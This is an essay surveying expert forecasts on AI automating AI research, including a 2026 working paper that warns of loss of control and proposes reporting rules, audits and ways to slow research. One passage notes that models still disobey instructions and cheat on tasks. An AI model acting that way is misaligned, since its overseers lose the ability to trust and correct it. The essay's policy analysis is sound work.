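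Researchers can call a risk urgent without thinking it likely. Sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about a shortage of computing power. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student said that a few ideas matter enormously and most are mediocre, but models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

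Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One reason is that the two groups had different experiences. A former lab researcher said that colleagues had repeatedly seen arguments about what AI couldn't do proved wrong. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI.

Each group also faced social pressure, so agreement within either is weaker evidence than it looks. Lab researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement, and some pointed out that believers were more likely to join a lab. One PhD student said that raising the subject in universities could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor from China said that people there also thought an explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies were mostly interested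 in selling applications.

According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected labs to keep their best research models to themselves, but the main text puts the figure at half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. Those who expected this mainly cited the advantage over rivals and the scarcity of chips. One former lab researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Other participants said labs can't hold their models back for long because they have to show investors growing revenue.

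### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the working paper by Chan and colleagues that contains the calculation of a tenfold acceleration discussed earlier. Several of its 22 authors are prominent. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Dawn Song is a Berkeley professor and a vice president at Meta. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek also contributed. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they all wrote in a personal capacity.

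The paper argues that AI is on course to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. The best systems can already finish some research tasks that take an expert hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could only manage tasks that take an expert seconds. Once systems reach expert level, one developer could run millions of copies to help build still better ones.

They describe three dangers:

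- AI could create threats faster than society can adapt to them. Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) recounts the paper's example of a virus and a vaccine. AI might speed up the design of both equally, but the virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver the vaccine.
- People could lose control of AI. They would have less time to notice problems and would understand less of the research, and flaws could pass from one system to the next. The authors think this could end with AI marginalising humanity or causing its extinction.
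- A company, a government or one branch of a government could gain so much power that the usual checks on it stopped working.

The paper's claims are much less certain than some of the headlines about it. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* reports that the paper calls its own evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the authors say the intelligence explosion has not begun, but the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point. They acknowledge that models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, that data and computing power are limited, and that training a large model takes three months or more. Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026) adds that they consider an explosion far from certain.

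They want governments to act anyway, because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. First, they want information. Large labs would have to report how much of their research they have automated, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI makes important research decisions. Independent auditors would work inside the companies, as American nuclear and banking regulators already do.

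Governments would also prepare ways to slow research down. The options include safety requirements for continued development, a limit on how much a model's capabilities may grow in a given period, isolated computer networks for AI research, and arrangements with data centres to shut down particular experiments. International agreements would let countries slow down together, using tools developed beforehand to check compliance. The proposals also include emergency plans for cyberattacks, disease outbreaks, mass job losses and loss of control, and means for citizens and courts to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

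The case for reporting is strong because it would be useful even if no explosion happened. A speed limit would be much harder to design. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration depended so heavily on the method that a lab could be well within a limit by one calculation and far over it by another. A forecaster in Field and colleagues' study had already noticed that the more precisely a rule defines its threshold, the less it may have to do with the danger. The paper itself warns that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite.

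A list of distinguished authors shows that the idea has moved into the mainstream, but not how many researchers agree with it. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part.

### Dates for automated research

People who give dates for the automation of AI research are often predicting different things.

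| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads most of Anthropic's research | mid-2027 |
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Near-full automation at Anthropic | plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, citing tentative extrapolations | September 2026 | AI could automate research projects that take months | by mid-2028 |
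| Jakub Pachocki | by June 2026 | A fully automated system of many research agents | by 2028 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |

Lermen (2026), a preprint, collects Pachocki's and Clark's forecasts and warns readers to keep the companies' commercial interests in mind. Pachocki also predicted an automated research intern by late 2026. His company, OpenAI, announced one in September, so the prediction came true by OpenAI's own definition.

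Many of the early dates depend on how fast AI's "time horizon" grows. This is METR's term for the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues in 2025 that AI might need about five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles every seven months, its average pace from 2019 to 2025, that would take almost three years, until mid-2028. If it doubles every four months, it would take 20 months, until spring 2027. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at four to four and a half months.

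Neither calculation shows when AI could run a lab. A 40-hour programming task with a clear goal is easier to practise and check than a week spent deciding what the lab should study.

### Expecting the loop to close soon

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast that AI will rapidly take over AI research. In its scenario, AI at a leading lab learns to do all the coding in early 2027, takes over the rest of the research within months, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of the year. *AI 2027* argues that AI will keep managing longer and longer tasks, and that once it can do the coding, it will help to automate the remaining skills.

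Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that because Anthropic's pace has doubled, the real world is several months ahead of that scenario. He writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, by a "naive extrapolation". If it came that quickly, he would expect it to go badly and probably kill everyone, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could appear, or people could stop the labs.

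The trend is his strongest evidence. AI has taken over more of the research each time anyone has measured it, and METR found no clear obstacle in the next twelve months. But the extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining human work as readily as it did the rest. If the remaining work is mostly judgement, automating it could take much longer.

### Fast progress with people in charge

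Dean Ball expects AI to speed up AI research greatly while people keep directing it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", which fits this view. A lab researcher in Field and colleagues' study objected to the "all or nothing view" of automation. He thought automation was already happening and would continue gradually.

This view fits the 2026 evidence best, because METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by assisting people. But the evidence comes from a time when labs still need people, so it can't show what labs will do once they don't. A professor in the same interviews predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

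RAND's 2026 simulations of a leading economy and a follower assume a speed-up from automated research rather than predict one, so they don't support any of these forecasts.

### The doubters

Yann LeCun thinks large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, a view he repeated in a September 2026 interview with the French magazine Alliancy. He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text has no reliable model of how the physical world works, so it can't foresee the results of its actions and plan as people and animals do. He wants researchers to build systems that learn such a model from video and other observations.

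If LeCun is right, making language models larger or training them with better algorithms will not produce a machine that matches people at everything. A narrower loop would still be possible, because an AI doesn't need to understand how a glass falls off a table to improve a training program. It might also eventually find the new design LeCun has in mind. His objection is a better argument against a quick route to general intelligence than against a large acceleration in software.

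The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable when a problem differs from their training examples. He thinks AI needs to combine them with the explicit rules and symbols used in older kinds of software. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. His objection matters for research, which consists largely of problems nobody has solved before. The agents that did all the engineering for two unpublished papers but failed to satisfy the original authors are a little evidence for his view. Since then OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, which is evidence against the idea that such systems can only repeat what they have seen.

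Ramez Naam's doubts, like his April argument that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, are about measurement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, and argued that if AI were already speeding itself up, the acceleration should be visible. Evidence can settle this argument, so it is more useful than a general claim that machines will never be creative. Its weakness is that the best models may spend months inside a lab before outsiders can test them.

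### Forecasts that were wrong

Both sides have made bad predictions. In the 1960s I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can within twenty years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing a little over 80 per cent of merged code at Anthropic, Amodei's company.

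By late 2025, even Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had moved his estimate for such a takeover later, to around 2030. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic is now ahead of the scenario, Kokotajlo may have made that change too soon.

Forecasts that were too cautious are just as easy to find. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how the best model would score on a hard programming test. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one recent set of problems soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. METR's team and Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated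 Anthropic's acceleration in 2026.

In these examples, the cautious forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would score on tests, and the bold ones overestimated how soon it would take over real work. This is consistent with rapid progress in the lab and slower progress towards replacing people. But a few famous mistakes are not a fair sample, and code at Anthropic blurs the distinction because it is both a test of AI and real work.

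### Who changed their mind in November

Mowshowitz reports that METR's November assessment led many people to expect automated research sooner. He changed his own view only slightly, and he thinks anyone who made a large change had been wrong to ignore what lab employees were already saying in public. That is a little unfair, because until November those claims came mostly from people with a stake in them, and it was reasonable to give more weight to outsiders who had seen the data.

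Karthik Tadepalli accepted that Anthropic was going faster but attributed more of the speedup to chips than to AI. The assessment leaves LeCun's and Marcus's main objections largely unanswered, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. It does more to weaken Naam's argument, since METR found an acceleration in models the public had not seen, though part of that acceleration may still be the catching up he suspected.

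*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why new data might not lead experts to agree. They start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same result can fit several views. Someone who thinks coding is the main constraint sees Anthropic's doubling as the start of something much larger, while someone who thinks the constraint is good judgement sees labs automating the easy work first and expects progress to level off.

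Field and colleagues tried to resolve this disagreement by asking people in advance what would change their minds. One participant proposed a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity from AI. In polls a year later, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold increase, but METR gave those polls little weight. For a milestone like this to settle the disagreement, people would also have to agree in advance on how to measure it.

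### Inside knowledge and self-interest

Lab employees know things outsiders don't, including how good the unreleased models are and which experiments failed. They also own shares in companies whose value depends on what people expect from AI. A warning that a product will soon improve itself can also be advertising for it. Rules written for dangerous AI could burden small competitors more than the companies that proposed them.

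On the other hand, many employees have asked for restrictions on their own work. In July 2026 more than 1,300 staff at frontier companies signed a letter calling on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They said that their companies were close to fully automating the research and that this would be seriously dangerous. People chose to sign, so the letter doesn't show what share of employees agree. But a slower pace could cost the signatories money, so salesmanship is a poor explanation for the letter.

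The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assessed the letter's claims in August. It found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. Insiders have good evidence about what their models do today, but no experience of a fully automated lab, so being an insider adds much less weight to their opinions about what happens after full automation.

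Most academic critics have neither the labs' data nor a large financial stake in being right, but some critics do have such a stake. LeCun left Meta to start a company that is developing the alternative to language models he recommends. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called Amodei's and Altman's warnings strange, because nobody is building more computing capacity than the people asking to slow down. His point about their behaviour is fair, but he sells them the chips, so a slowdown would hurt his business.

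METR comes closest to having inside data without a financial stake, but it could publish only part of what it saw. The reporting rules that Chan and colleagues propose would let more outsiders check the labs' claims.
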